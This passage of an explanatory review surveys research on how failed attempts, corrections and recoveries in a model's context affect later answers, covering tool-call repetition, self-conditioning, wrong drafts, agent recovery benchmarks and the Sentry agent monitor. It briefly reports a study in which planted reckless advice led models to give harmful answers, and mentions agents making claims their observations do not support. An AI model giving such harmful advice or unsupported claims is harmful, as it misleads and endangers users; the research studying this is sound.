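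A conversation that shows only one guided recovery as evidence of the assistant's reliability resembles the last row of the table more than the first, because the only report that anyone checked was false. The assistant might learn to check its work, or it might learn that its first answer is wrong whenever the user questions it. In the second case, it would retract true reports as readily as false ones. The analogy is loose, because the corrective prompt showed a prediction for every new text and asked for the correct label, while an ordinary request doesn't invite the assistant to overturn anything. The experiment also used eight examples, small models, bare labels and no instructions. A preliminary test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that corrections might work better in tasks with several steps of reasoning.

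There is some evidence for that suggestion. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) showed seven models eight mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution and a correct one. On average, the models did better than when they saw only correct solutions. Llama 3 70B solved 48.4% of new competition problems after seeing both kinds of solution and 43.9% after seeing only correct ones. On grade-school problems, it solved 93.3% and 91.8%, respectively. Explaining each mistake brought no further benefit on average.

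The gain was not universal. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, solved fewer new grade-school problems after seeing wrong solutions (60.5% against 63.1%). But it became much better at judging whether a given solution was correct (its score rose from 50.5 to 64.2) and at repairing wrong ones (from 17.2% to 31.1%). A recovery might similarly help an assistant deal with an error that someone has pointed out, without making the next error less likely.

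Two differences may explain why Alazraki and colleagues found a benefit where corrective prompts failed. Their models were solving new problems, so they had no earlier answers to reverse. A wrong solution also shows where the reasoning failed, unlike a wrong label. The wrong solutions came from older models, so the experiment does not show whether a model learns equally well from its own mistakes.

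### The assistant's own turns and pasted examples

The same text can influence a model strongly or hardly at all, depending on how the prompt presents it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, using bad examples rather than good ones. They gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, either as answers to continue from or as documents to consult, then asked questions on other topics and counted harmful answers. On a susceptible Gemini model, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as answers.

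The speaker's role mattered less than one might expect. When the advice appeared in genuine earlier assistant turns, with nothing suggesting that the model should continue in the same way, harmful answers stayed below 5%. An explicit cue to continue raised the rate by about 45 percentage points on Gemini, whether the text came from the assistant's turns or from a tool. On Grok 4.1, the cue had an effect when the text was in the assistant's turns but little effect when it came from a tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two original presentations.

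These results only partly support the idea that a recovery in the assistant's own turns has more influence than one the user pastes in, on the grounds that it records what this assistant actually did. If the results carry over to good conduct, a well-handled failure should have little effect when the user pastes it in as background reading, and more when the user presents it as the way to handle failures from now on. The assistant's own recovery might likewise have little influence beyond the case at hand until the user says to handle later failures the same way.

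Results from bad examples may not carry over to good ones. Post-training discourages reckless advice, so a model that ignores eight reckless answers may be resisting their content and might still follow eight careful ones. Liu and colleagues included safe advice as a control, but they counted only harmful answers, which were already at zero, so their experiment could not detect an improvement.

### Average gain, variation and transfer

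There are three separate questions here: whether recoveries help on average, whether a particular recovery will help, and whether the help extends to different kinds of failure. The answers often differ in the experiments above. For instance, Liu and colleagues found that all ten sets of financial advice shifted the Gemini model in the same direction, but by anywhere from 11 to 41 percentage points. When Qiu and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 32 edited examples, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.0% with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Results from single examples would probably vary more. An experimenter who inserted the same recovery into a thousand conversations would estimate that recovery's effect precisely but learn little about others.

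A better next answer may also fail to improve performance on the whole task. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied a language model playing games whose rules it had to work out. In six of eight serious errors, the model had found a useful rule but then misread evidence in its own tool output or compared it incorrectly. The researchers sampled new replies from the point of each error. Adding a note that stated the missed fact made the model's next step more likely to match the one taken in a successful playthrough, while adding five sentences advising it to check had no such effect.

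The researchers then tested whether such help improved complete games. They combined it with error reports from failing code and a reset that the model could request. The average score was 19.19 over 975 plays with this package and 18.84 over 975 plays without it. The difference of 0.35 was smaller than its standard error of 0.67, and most of it came from two games that the researchers had used to develop the package. For the coding assistant, the equivalent of the note is the name of the correct folder, which could fix the next path without improving the rest of the session.

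## Why do failed attempts keep influencing a model after they are corrected?

In several experiments, leaving failed attempts in the history made further errors more likely, even when the prompt stated plainly that the attempts were wrong. Those experiments mostly left the failures uncorrected, so they are only indirect evidence about corrected ones.

The model may copy part of a failed attempt, such as the wrong path in the sales script. It may also treat the error as evidence of what kind of assistant is replying, as the Bayesian account suggests, and then make unrelated errors.

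### Copying a failed call

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text so far determines how probable each possible next token is. Some of the model's attention components, called induction heads, match the most recent words with an earlier passage and raise the probability of whatever followed that passage.

When the coding assistant calls a tool with a wrong path, the call and its error message enter the history. The goal has not changed, so the model is likely to begin its next call with the same tool name. That name matches the start of the failed call, which makes the same argument more probable, and then the same path, as each copied token lengthens the match. The error message should make this repetition less likely by marking the call as a bad choice.

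Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the net result in six small assistant models. The measure, corrective gain, compares the log probability of the failed call before and after the failure enters the history:

corrective gain = log P(failed call, before the attempt) − log P(failed call, after the attempt and its error message)

The gain is positive if the record of the failure made the same call less likely, as developers intend, and negative if it made the call more likely.

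To find the cause, Gumaan also tested a history in which the tool acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This neutral reply splits the change into two parts:

−(corrective gain) = effect of the text being present + effect of marking it as failed

The effect of presence is the change in the log probability of repeating a call when that call and a neutral reply are added to the history. The effect of marking is the further change when an error message replaces the neutral reply. If a model used error messages well, marking would make a repeat much less likely.

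The main test used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan created each failing call by altering a correct one, for instance by dropping a required argument, so that the failures were identical for every model. All six models had a negative corrective gain, averaging −17.38 nats. That is about 1 nat per token, which makes each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as probable.

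Gumaan also compared the probabilities of four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward. The last column of the table shows how often the model would produce the failed call word for word if it always chose the most probable token, which it never did before the failure.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share before | Share after | Exact repeats after |
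|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

The presence of the failed text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message accounted for the rest, because it made a repeat slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests the reason is that explaining the error meant naming the tool and the argument again. In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs after seeing real error output. There the error messages slightly reduced repetition, so these models could evidently make some use of them, but not enough to offset the much stronger effect of copying.

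Copying also made the correct call more likely, since it shared most of its text with the failed call. But the failed call's log-probability rose much more, so the correct call became 13.12 nats less likely relative to the failed call. When the history contained a different wrong call instead, the original failed call was 13.71 nats less likely, so most of the effect depended on the exact wording.

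The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants. Within each family, the problem was milder in the larger models, mainly because they copied less. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate. These results establish a mechanism in small models but are weak evidence of how strong it is in large ones.

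### Which remedies reduce repetition

If copying causes the repeats, a clearer error message should help little, and removing the failed text should help more. Gumaan's measurements fit this. Shortening the error message, making it more detailed, or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference. An error message that quoted the failed call made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely, and a second identical failure added 3.33 nats. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text, not from the diagnosis.

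Gumaan then had one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks on its own, with up to six steps for each. The model always output the most probable token.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 42% | 31% |
| Keep both and add an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
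| Delete the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| Replace the call and block exact repeats | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition. It restored the context that had produced the error, and a model that always picks the most probable token will respond to the same context in the same way. An assistant that samples tokens with some randomness might respond differently. Still, a user who rewinds a conversation may need to add something new, such as the correct folder.

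Less repetition did not lead to more success. In one task, the model had to write a converted distance to a file. It put a piece of Python code where the tool accepted only a plain value, and repeated the call until it ran out of steps. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model made the same mistake and added fragments of the error message to the call. The instruction not to repeat raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, or four tasks, without clearly reducing repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and the success rates are rough estimates because they come from one very small model and 24 tasks.

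### Errors on earlier steps

Copying a failed call is a risk mainly when the model faces the same step again. But an error could also lower accuracy on the next step, which needs a different answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) called this effect self-conditioning and tested it with a simple task. The prompt gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

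Accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. Earlier errors could have caused this, but so could the length itself, since models do worse with long inputs. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length of the history stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the planted errors. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

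Without intermediate reasoning, the models became less accurate at turn 100 as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long histories better, but they did not handle errors better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers increased.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and ordinary in-context learning both occur because the model continues the pattern in its input. On this view, a history full of wrong totals is evidence that the assistant replying is error-prone. The experiment doesn't prove this interpretation, but it explains the result better than copying one particular wrong answer would, because the total changes at every turn.

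Qwen3 models did not show the effect in their reasoning mode, called thinking. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have handled each turn independently. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason still became less accurate as the errors increased.

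Adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20–48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. That estimate depends on their reading of the descriptions, and an agent may repeat mistakes because the task is too hard for it, regardless of its history.

### Wrong answers to the same problem

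Users often ask a model to retry a problem while its failed attempt is still in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models in this situation on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. They selected problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, then gave each tested model one or two of the wrong solutions. They instructed the model to check each wrong solution for errors before solving the problem.

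Wrong drafts typically lowered scores by 10–20%, but on the number puzzle Game of 24, one wrong draft lowered the eight open models' scores by 20 to 43 percentage points. The scores of the three commercial models, which Cheng and colleagues tested only on competition mathematics, fell much less. GPT-5's score fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on problems from HMMT 2025, but only from 88.8% to 88.1% on those from AIME 2024. One wrong draft did not change Gemini 3 Pro's score on either set.

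In Game of 24, the models also borrowed the structure of the wrong drafts they were shown, even when they didn't copy the whole answer. The player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. Cheng and colleagues counted how many insertions, deletions and relabelings it would take to turn the model's tree into the draft's. Solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

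Cheng and colleagues tested whether the problem would disappear if the model was told that the draft was wrong. They labeled the draft as incorrect several times in the prompt and warned against copying its answer. In another version, the model first outlined a strategy without seeing the draft, then extracted only the draft's correct and useful steps, and finally solved the problem with those steps in view. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 HMMT 2025 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

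| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft labeled wrong | Draft filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 45.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 42.9 |

The label recovered most of the loss for Nemotron-32B, but GPT-OSS-120B did even worse with it. Filtering worked better on this test, but it requires several extra passes through the model, and scores on some other tasks were still clearly lower than without a draft. On a code-reasoning test, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 75.8% without a draft and 62.9% with a filtered one.

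Even when a model recognized on its own that a draft was wrong, the draft sometimes still affected its answer. Cheng and colleagues looked only at replies in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those replies, the Nemotron models did better on all the mathematics sets than they had without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 33.9% on HMMT 2025, compared with 57.2% without one. Selecting these replies biases the scores upward, because a model is more likely to judge the draft correctly when it understands the problem.

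Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its score on AIME 2024 problems with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had achieved without a draft. On AIME 2025, the gain was only 2 points. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts, so teaching a model to disregard failed attempts may reduce how much it benefits from good ones.

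### Repeated mistakes

Real conversations may contain the same mistake several times. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers, which nobody corrected, either in a user's suggestion or in the assistant's earlier turns. In the second case, the user repeated the question after each wrong answer without commenting on it.

The models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were frontier models in 2025 or early 2026. Across the two kinds of planted error, performance fell by about 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on programming. The programming drop was 36% after five wrong answers from the assistant and 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. The programming test used 50 problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, so these losses come from problems the models were already unreliable on.

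Nam and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in the conversation history, mainly testing three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Averaged across six sets of multiple-choice questions, performance fell by 10–42%, depending on the model, after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five. Repeating a wrong answer in the history also made it a larger share of the models' errors. On difficult science questions with four options, seven open models chose the planted wrong answer in 45–87% of their errors when it appeared twice and in 75–99% when it appeared ten times. Picking evenly among the three wrong options would have given about 33%.

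The planted answers in these multiple-choice tests were random wrong options, not mistakes the models were especially likely to make. A model's initial accuracy was only weakly related to its accuracy after the planted mistakes.

Correct answers influence later attempts similarly. When the history showed the same working program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced only one distinct program in 50 attempts on three of five problems. After a user guides an assistant to a successful repair, the assistant may therefore be less likely to try other methods, which is useful only if the next problem calls for the same one.

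Nam and colleagues also tried to correct the problem with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. They planted wrong answers in the prompts, rewarded correct replies, and compared the results with the same training without planted errors. Averaged over the three small models and all the tests, the models trained with planted errors scored 43% higher in relative terms after mistakes by the assistant and 60% higher after mistakes by the user. The gains varied widely. After three planted mistakes, Gemma-2-2B averaged 28.8% on three reasoning tests when trained without planted errors and 46.4% when trained with them. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.6% and 58.4%, although it improved from 47.3% to 65.2% on social reasoning.

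Some of these gains came on types of questions the models had not seen in training. But the training did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts. Nam and colleagues explain that ignoring a planted mistake only preserves an ability the model already has, while correcting a genuine mistake requires it to solve a problem it has just failed. Their main tests also contained only wrong answers, so they could not show whether the models had become worse at using right ones, as GPT-OSS-20B did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

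### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled. Cheng and colleagues also enabled thinking, but a single wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score on Game of 24 from 78.5% to 43.4%.

The most likely explanation is that a failed attempt's influence depends on how the error relates to the current question. In the running-total task, each earlier answer belonged to an earlier step, and the words the user supplied contained everything needed to recalculate the total, so a model that reasoned could ignore its old answers. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the draft was a possible answer to the same question the model had to solve, and it included plausible steps that the model could reuse.

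The studies differ in other ways too. Cheng and colleagues used harder problems and full solutions instead of single numbers, and told the model to examine the draft. That instruction doesn't explain the whole difference. When they removed the instruction, GPT-OSS-20B's score on HMMT 2025 rose from 20.5% to 42.3%, still well below the 58.6% it scored without a draft, and several other models hardly improved or did worse.

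Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, but its accuracy fell when Nam and colleagues planted bare wrong answers to the same spatial problem. When Cheng and colleagues gave it one wrong draft, its score fell only from 100% to 95% on AIME 2024 and did not fall on HMMT 2025. Nam and colleagues limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens, repeated the mistake and did not ask the model to check it. Any of these differences could explain the larger drop.

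Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model best when the model can work out the next step without its earlier answers. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied only how the error relates to the question. It suggests that the coding assistant is at greatest risk when it repeatedly tries to fix the same error. A wrong path from an hour ago should do less harm when the assistant is dealing with a web service timeout, at least if the model reasons before it acts.

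### When keeping the history helped

Deleting failed attempts also deletes information about what the model has tried. In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that this information could be useful. In their system, GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a program for a competitive programming problem and submits it to an online judge. If the program fails, a second model suggests a fix and the first model tries again, up to three times.

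On 47 problems, Tabassum and colleagues compared a version that kept the whole conversation with one that cleared it before each attempt. Both versions gave the model the latest verdict and suggested fix. Keeping the history raised the share of problems solved by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points and made repeated errors 2.9 to 3.5 times less common.

A gap of that size amounts to only four or five problems out of 47. The 95% confidence intervals for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 started at zero, and the p-value for GPT-5 was about 0.063, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The measure of repetition is also coarse. It counts an error as repeated if the judge gives the same type of verdict, such as "wrong answer", twice in a row, even if the two programs have different bugs. A change from "wrong answer" to "too slow" counts as a new type of error, whether or not the program is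 closer to a solution.

Despite these limits, the result is compatible with the evidence of harm. The history contained a new diagnosis after every failure, while the mistakes planted by Nam and colleagues had no such diagnosis. Tabassum and colleagues also had the models generate text with very little randomness, so a model with no record of its earlier attempts might well repeat one, as Gumaan's agent did after its failed steps had disappeared. The cleared version still included the latest failure, so the experiment compares a longer record with a shorter one, not with a clean context.

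### A history with both the failure and its correction

No experiment has tested such a history directly. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who gave models up to four drafts of the same problem, some correct and some wrong. Correct drafts generally raised scores by a large amount. But when wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones, some models still struggled, notably GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-32B on science questions and code. The drafts were separate solutions, so this test doesn't show what happens when one text explicitly corrects another.

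If the user asks the coding assistant to rerun the sales script, the assistant can copy either the wrong path or the right one from earlier in the conversation. It will probably copy the right one most of the time, because that path appears next to a successful result, but it will probably be less reliable if it tried several wrong paths first.

A correction could also influence a model too much. After eight corrections, the models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested seemed to reverse even their correct answers. It is unknown whether a single correction has any such effect.

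Neither path is worth copying for a different kind of failure, such as the timeout. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that the error could still lower later accuracy in a model that doesn't reason first, but they didn't test whether a repair would cancel the effect.

The wording of the user's correction may also matter. Quoting the wrong path adds another copy of it to the history, which made repetition more likely in Gumaan's small models. Naming only the right path avoids this. After a long series of failed repairs, the user could also start a new conversation with a short note giving the cause of the error and the command that worked. The note would keep the lesson without the failed text, much like the descriptions and filtered drafts that helped in these experiments, although nobody has tested this on a completed recovery.

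## Does recovering once help an agent recover again?

Duan and colleagues come closest to answering this question directly, because they followed agents from one resolved error to later errors in the same run. Agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. This gap could reflect learning, or it could arise because some types of error are easier to fix than others.

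### How often agents recover unaided

Duan and colleagues' dataset, ReInBench, contains runs by four models, all since replaced by newer versions. Three worked on OSWorld tasks, in which an agent operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The fourth, GPT-5, worked on websites.

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
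| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run and settled the labels by discussion. They counted an error as resolved only if the record showed that the obstacle was gone before the run ended, whether the agent had undone the mistake or found another route. If an agent resolved an error and later made it again, the repeat counted as a new error. The researchers could see the models' labels while they worked, which may have influenced their judgments.

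Across all four models, agents resolved 51.7% of their errors. The tasks account for only part of the difference between models. On tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4%. The GPT-5 figure is harder to compare because its tasks were different and its records contained no screenshots to confirm a recovery.

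The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld tasks and three on websites, and the slowest recovery took 78. When agents visibly recognized an error, they usually did so after about one step, and on OSWorld tasks they resolved 73.3% of these errors within two more steps.

### The next error after a recovery

To test whether one recovery helps an agent make another, Duan and colleagues identified 613 pairs of errors from the same run in which the agent resolved the first error before the second began. They sorted the pairs by whether both errors were of the same type. For example, typing into the wrong field twice is a same-type pair, while typing into the wrong field and later entering a wrong file path is a different-type pair.

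| Pair | Number | Later error resolved | Later recovery at least as fast as the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | 200 | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| All | 613 | 56.8% | 63.5% |

Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from one error helps agents with later errors of the same type, perhaps because they can reuse the feedback and the corrective actions. They say there is limited evidence that it helps with errors of a different type. If the same pattern held for the invented coding assistant, fixing one wrong path would help it with a second wrong path but not with the timeout. However, ReInBench contains only self-recoveries, so it has no cases where a user guided the first repair.

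The same-type rate is 24 percentage points above the overall rate of 51.7%, but the two rates cover different mixtures of errors. A same-type pair can exist only if the agent has already resolved an error of that type, so the pairs contain mostly errors that agents can resolve. Suppose, for illustration, that agents learn nothing from recovering, and that half of all errors are of easy types, which they resolve 80% of the time, and half are of hard types, which they resolve 20% of the time. The overall rate is then 50%, and 80% of the resolved errors are easy. If each resolved error is followed by another of the same type, agents resolve 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% of the later ones. With rates of 86% and 14%, the figure is 76%, the same as in ReInBench. A later error of an unrelated type would still have a 50% chance of being resolved, close to the observed 47.5%.

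The calculation shows that comparing the same-type recovery rate with the overall rate can't separate learning from selection. It doesn't rule out learning, because nobody knows how much recovery rates differ between types of error. A better test would take errors of one type, made by one model at similar points in similar tasks, and compare recovery rates with and without an earlier recovery.

Differences between models could also distort the comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made almost two errors per run, while the others averaged about one or fewer, so it probably produced a large share of the pairs. But the mix of models can't explain the same-type rate by itself, since even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four, resolved only 65.9% of its errors overall. Easy types of error, easy tasks and capable models could together explain more of that rate than any one of them alone.

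The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Duan and colleagues paired every resolved error with every error that began after it. A run with two errors yields at most one pair, but a run in which the agent makes and resolves ten errors in turn yields 45. Five such runs would supply more than 200 same-type pairs if each repeated a single type of error. Runs with many recoveries therefore count far more than others, and a margin of error calculated as if the pairs were independent would be too narrow.

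For different-type pairs, the later recovery rate was about 4 points below the overall rate. This shortfall could be chance, since the standard error would be about 2.5 points even if the 413 pairs were independent, so it doesn't show that recovering from one error makes an agent worse at handling others. Later errors also leave the agent less time before the run ends, and runs with several errors may involve harder tasks. Either could hide a small benefit from the earlier recovery.

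There is no comparison group of similar runs in which the agent made the first error but did not resolve it. ReInBench contains 678 unresolved errors, so researchers could build such a group for different-type pairs. Building one for same-type pairs would be difficult because the annotators counted repeated failed attempts at the same obstacle as a single error, so an agent that never resolved its first wrong path would rarely have a second one on record. Even with such a group, agents that resolve their first error may differ in other ways from those that don't, and only random assignment could remove that doubt.

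The pairs also leave out the most useful kind of learning, which is learning to avoid the error. An agent that learned from its first wrong path might never take another, and its run would then contribute no same-type pair. In every such pair, the agent made the same type of mistake again after fixing it, which also fits the pull of failed attempts that Gumaan measured. To detect avoidance, researchers would have to count how often agents repeat a type of error after recovering from it, relative to how often they have the chance to.

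### Does the second recovery come faster?

The speed figures count ties as successes, and ties must be common when the median recovery takes two steps. An agent that applied the same two-step fix to every wrong path would score 100% without getting any faster.

If the two recovery times in a pair came from the same distribution, the later recovery would be at least as fast as the earlier one in half of the untied pairs and all of the tied ones. With ties in 30% of pairs, that would be 65%, slightly more than the 63.5% that Duan and colleagues found for all pairs. The 79.4% for same-type pairs would require ties in about 59% of them, which is plausible if agents repeat the same fix, but some may also have become faster. The 52.5% for different-type pairs would require ties in only 5% of them, so the later recovery may, if anything, have been slower.

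### Recovery and finishing the task

Agents completed tasks no more often when they resolved only some of their errors than when they resolved none. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, the completion rate was 60.0% when agents resolved every error, 20.6% when they resolved none, and 18.0% when they resolved some but not all.

One reason may be that a single unresolved error is enough to block a task. The number of errors probably matters too, since a run needs at least two errors to count as a partial recovery, while a run with no recovery may have only one. Agents in the partial group may have had harder tasks, and their recoveries may have helped but not enough to offset the extra difficulty.

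### Predicting recovery and deciding when to step in

If an agent will soon resolve an error by itself, outside help wastes time and may interrupt it. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, a predictor that estimates, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will recover. Its input is the task and up to five recent steps, including the agent's reasoning and any screenshots. ReCoF combines classifiers trained on how earlier errors turned out with a language model that uses the same steps to make its own prediction. A final layer merges the two and can give the classifiers more or less weight depending on the language model's prediction.

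The table shows macro-F1 scores for errors in OSWorld tasks that the predictor had not seen in training. The last two columns show what share of the unresolved errors ReCoF identified and how often it was right when it predicted that an error would stay unresolved.

| Model | Best other method | ReCoF | Unresolved errors identified | Correct predictions of non-recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 73.5 | 74.7% | 69.6% |
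| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7 | 73.0 | 58.9% | 71.1% |

A supervisor who stepped in only when ReCoF predicted non-recovery would miss a quarter to two-fifths of the errors that needed help. Nearly three in ten interventions would go to agents that would have recovered anyway. The supervisor would also need another way to detect errors, because ReCoF was given the step at which each error occurred. Waiting briefly still makes sense, since many agents recover within two or three steps. Waiting is riskier when the agent is making a payment or deleting something, because two more steps may do damage that can't be undone.

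Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show whether help would work. An agent may be stuck on an error that no advice can fix, or help may disrupt a run that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both possibilities in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using a design that ReInBench lacks. They gave an agent outdated information about a simulated household or withheld information, then continued the run twice from the same state, once with a fresh observation and once without. They counted a rescue when only the run with the fresh observation succeeded, and a harm when only the run without it did. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so a small average can hide many rescues and harms.

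Xiao and colleagues used these paired runs to train a rule for when to intervene. In 300 test runs with Qwen3-14B, the rule raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, a gain of nine runs, and never interrupted an agent whose information was correct. The intervention supplied new information about the environment, not a lesson from an earlier recovery.

### Sentry: lessons from many recoveries

Sentry, a program that monitors an agent while it works, supplies such lessons and is designed to learn from the recoveries it observes (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026). If the agent proposes an action that the environment can't carry out, Sentry prompts it for a corrected one. Otherwise, it checks the agent's last five steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated searches or claims that the agent's observations don't support.

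When Sentry detects such a problem, it sends the agent a diagnosis, general advice and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. The lessons come from a file that Ji and colleagues call a playbook. Ten steps later, Sentry judges whether the agent has stopped the faulty behavior and resumed useful work, and it adds a new lesson to the playbook only if the agent has done both. One lesson from a shopping task is, in effect, to buy an item that meets the user's firm requirements when the purchase button is visible, instead of searching further.

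Ji and colleagues tested the guidance by copying runs at 200 points where Sentry had detected a problem. One copy received guidance, the other did not, and neither received any later help. The agents recovered in 60.5% of the copies with guidance and 33.5% of those without. Only the agent with guidance recovered in 66 pairs, and only the agent without it recovered in 12. Guidance therefore prevented recovery in about one in six of the 67 pairs where the agent recovered unaided.

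Sentry itself judged these recoveries, using the same model that controlled the agent. Human reviewers agreed with 81.8% of its verdicts in a separate sample. The copy with guidance also did better on final task scores, which don't depend on Sentry's verdicts. It scored higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25, and the same in 101.

This is strong evidence that the guidance helped with the current error. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from lessons about earlier recoveries, because the message also contained a diagnosis and general advice. In another experiment that comes closer to measuring this, Ji and colleagues built the playbook on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. WebShop is a simulated shop, scored by average reward. Mind2Web Replay uses recorded web tasks, scored by the share of steps the agent completed in order.

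| Setting | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry without lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Sentry with a fixed set of lessons | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, with all lessons always in the agent's context | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Sentry with lessons, adding new ones | 0.495 | 0.729 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the agent receives lessons when it gets into trouble. The lessons raised both scores by more than 0.11, which shows that text about earlier recoveries can help an agent handle later failures, even in other tasks. Sentry stored each lesson only after checking that the agent had recovered. In a separate test on WebShop, skipping this check lowered the reward from 0.468 to 0.343.

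Sentry also scored higher when its lessons matched the current failure more closely. Ji and colleagues varied how Sentry chose lessons on the same test tasks. With lessons that shared a specific label with the failure, such as "repetition" or "hallucination", the WebShop reward was 0.50. It was 0.43 with lessons matched only by broad type, 0.39 with no matching rule and 0.33 with lessons chosen at random. Scores on Mind2Web Replay fell in the same order, from 0.73 to 0.55.

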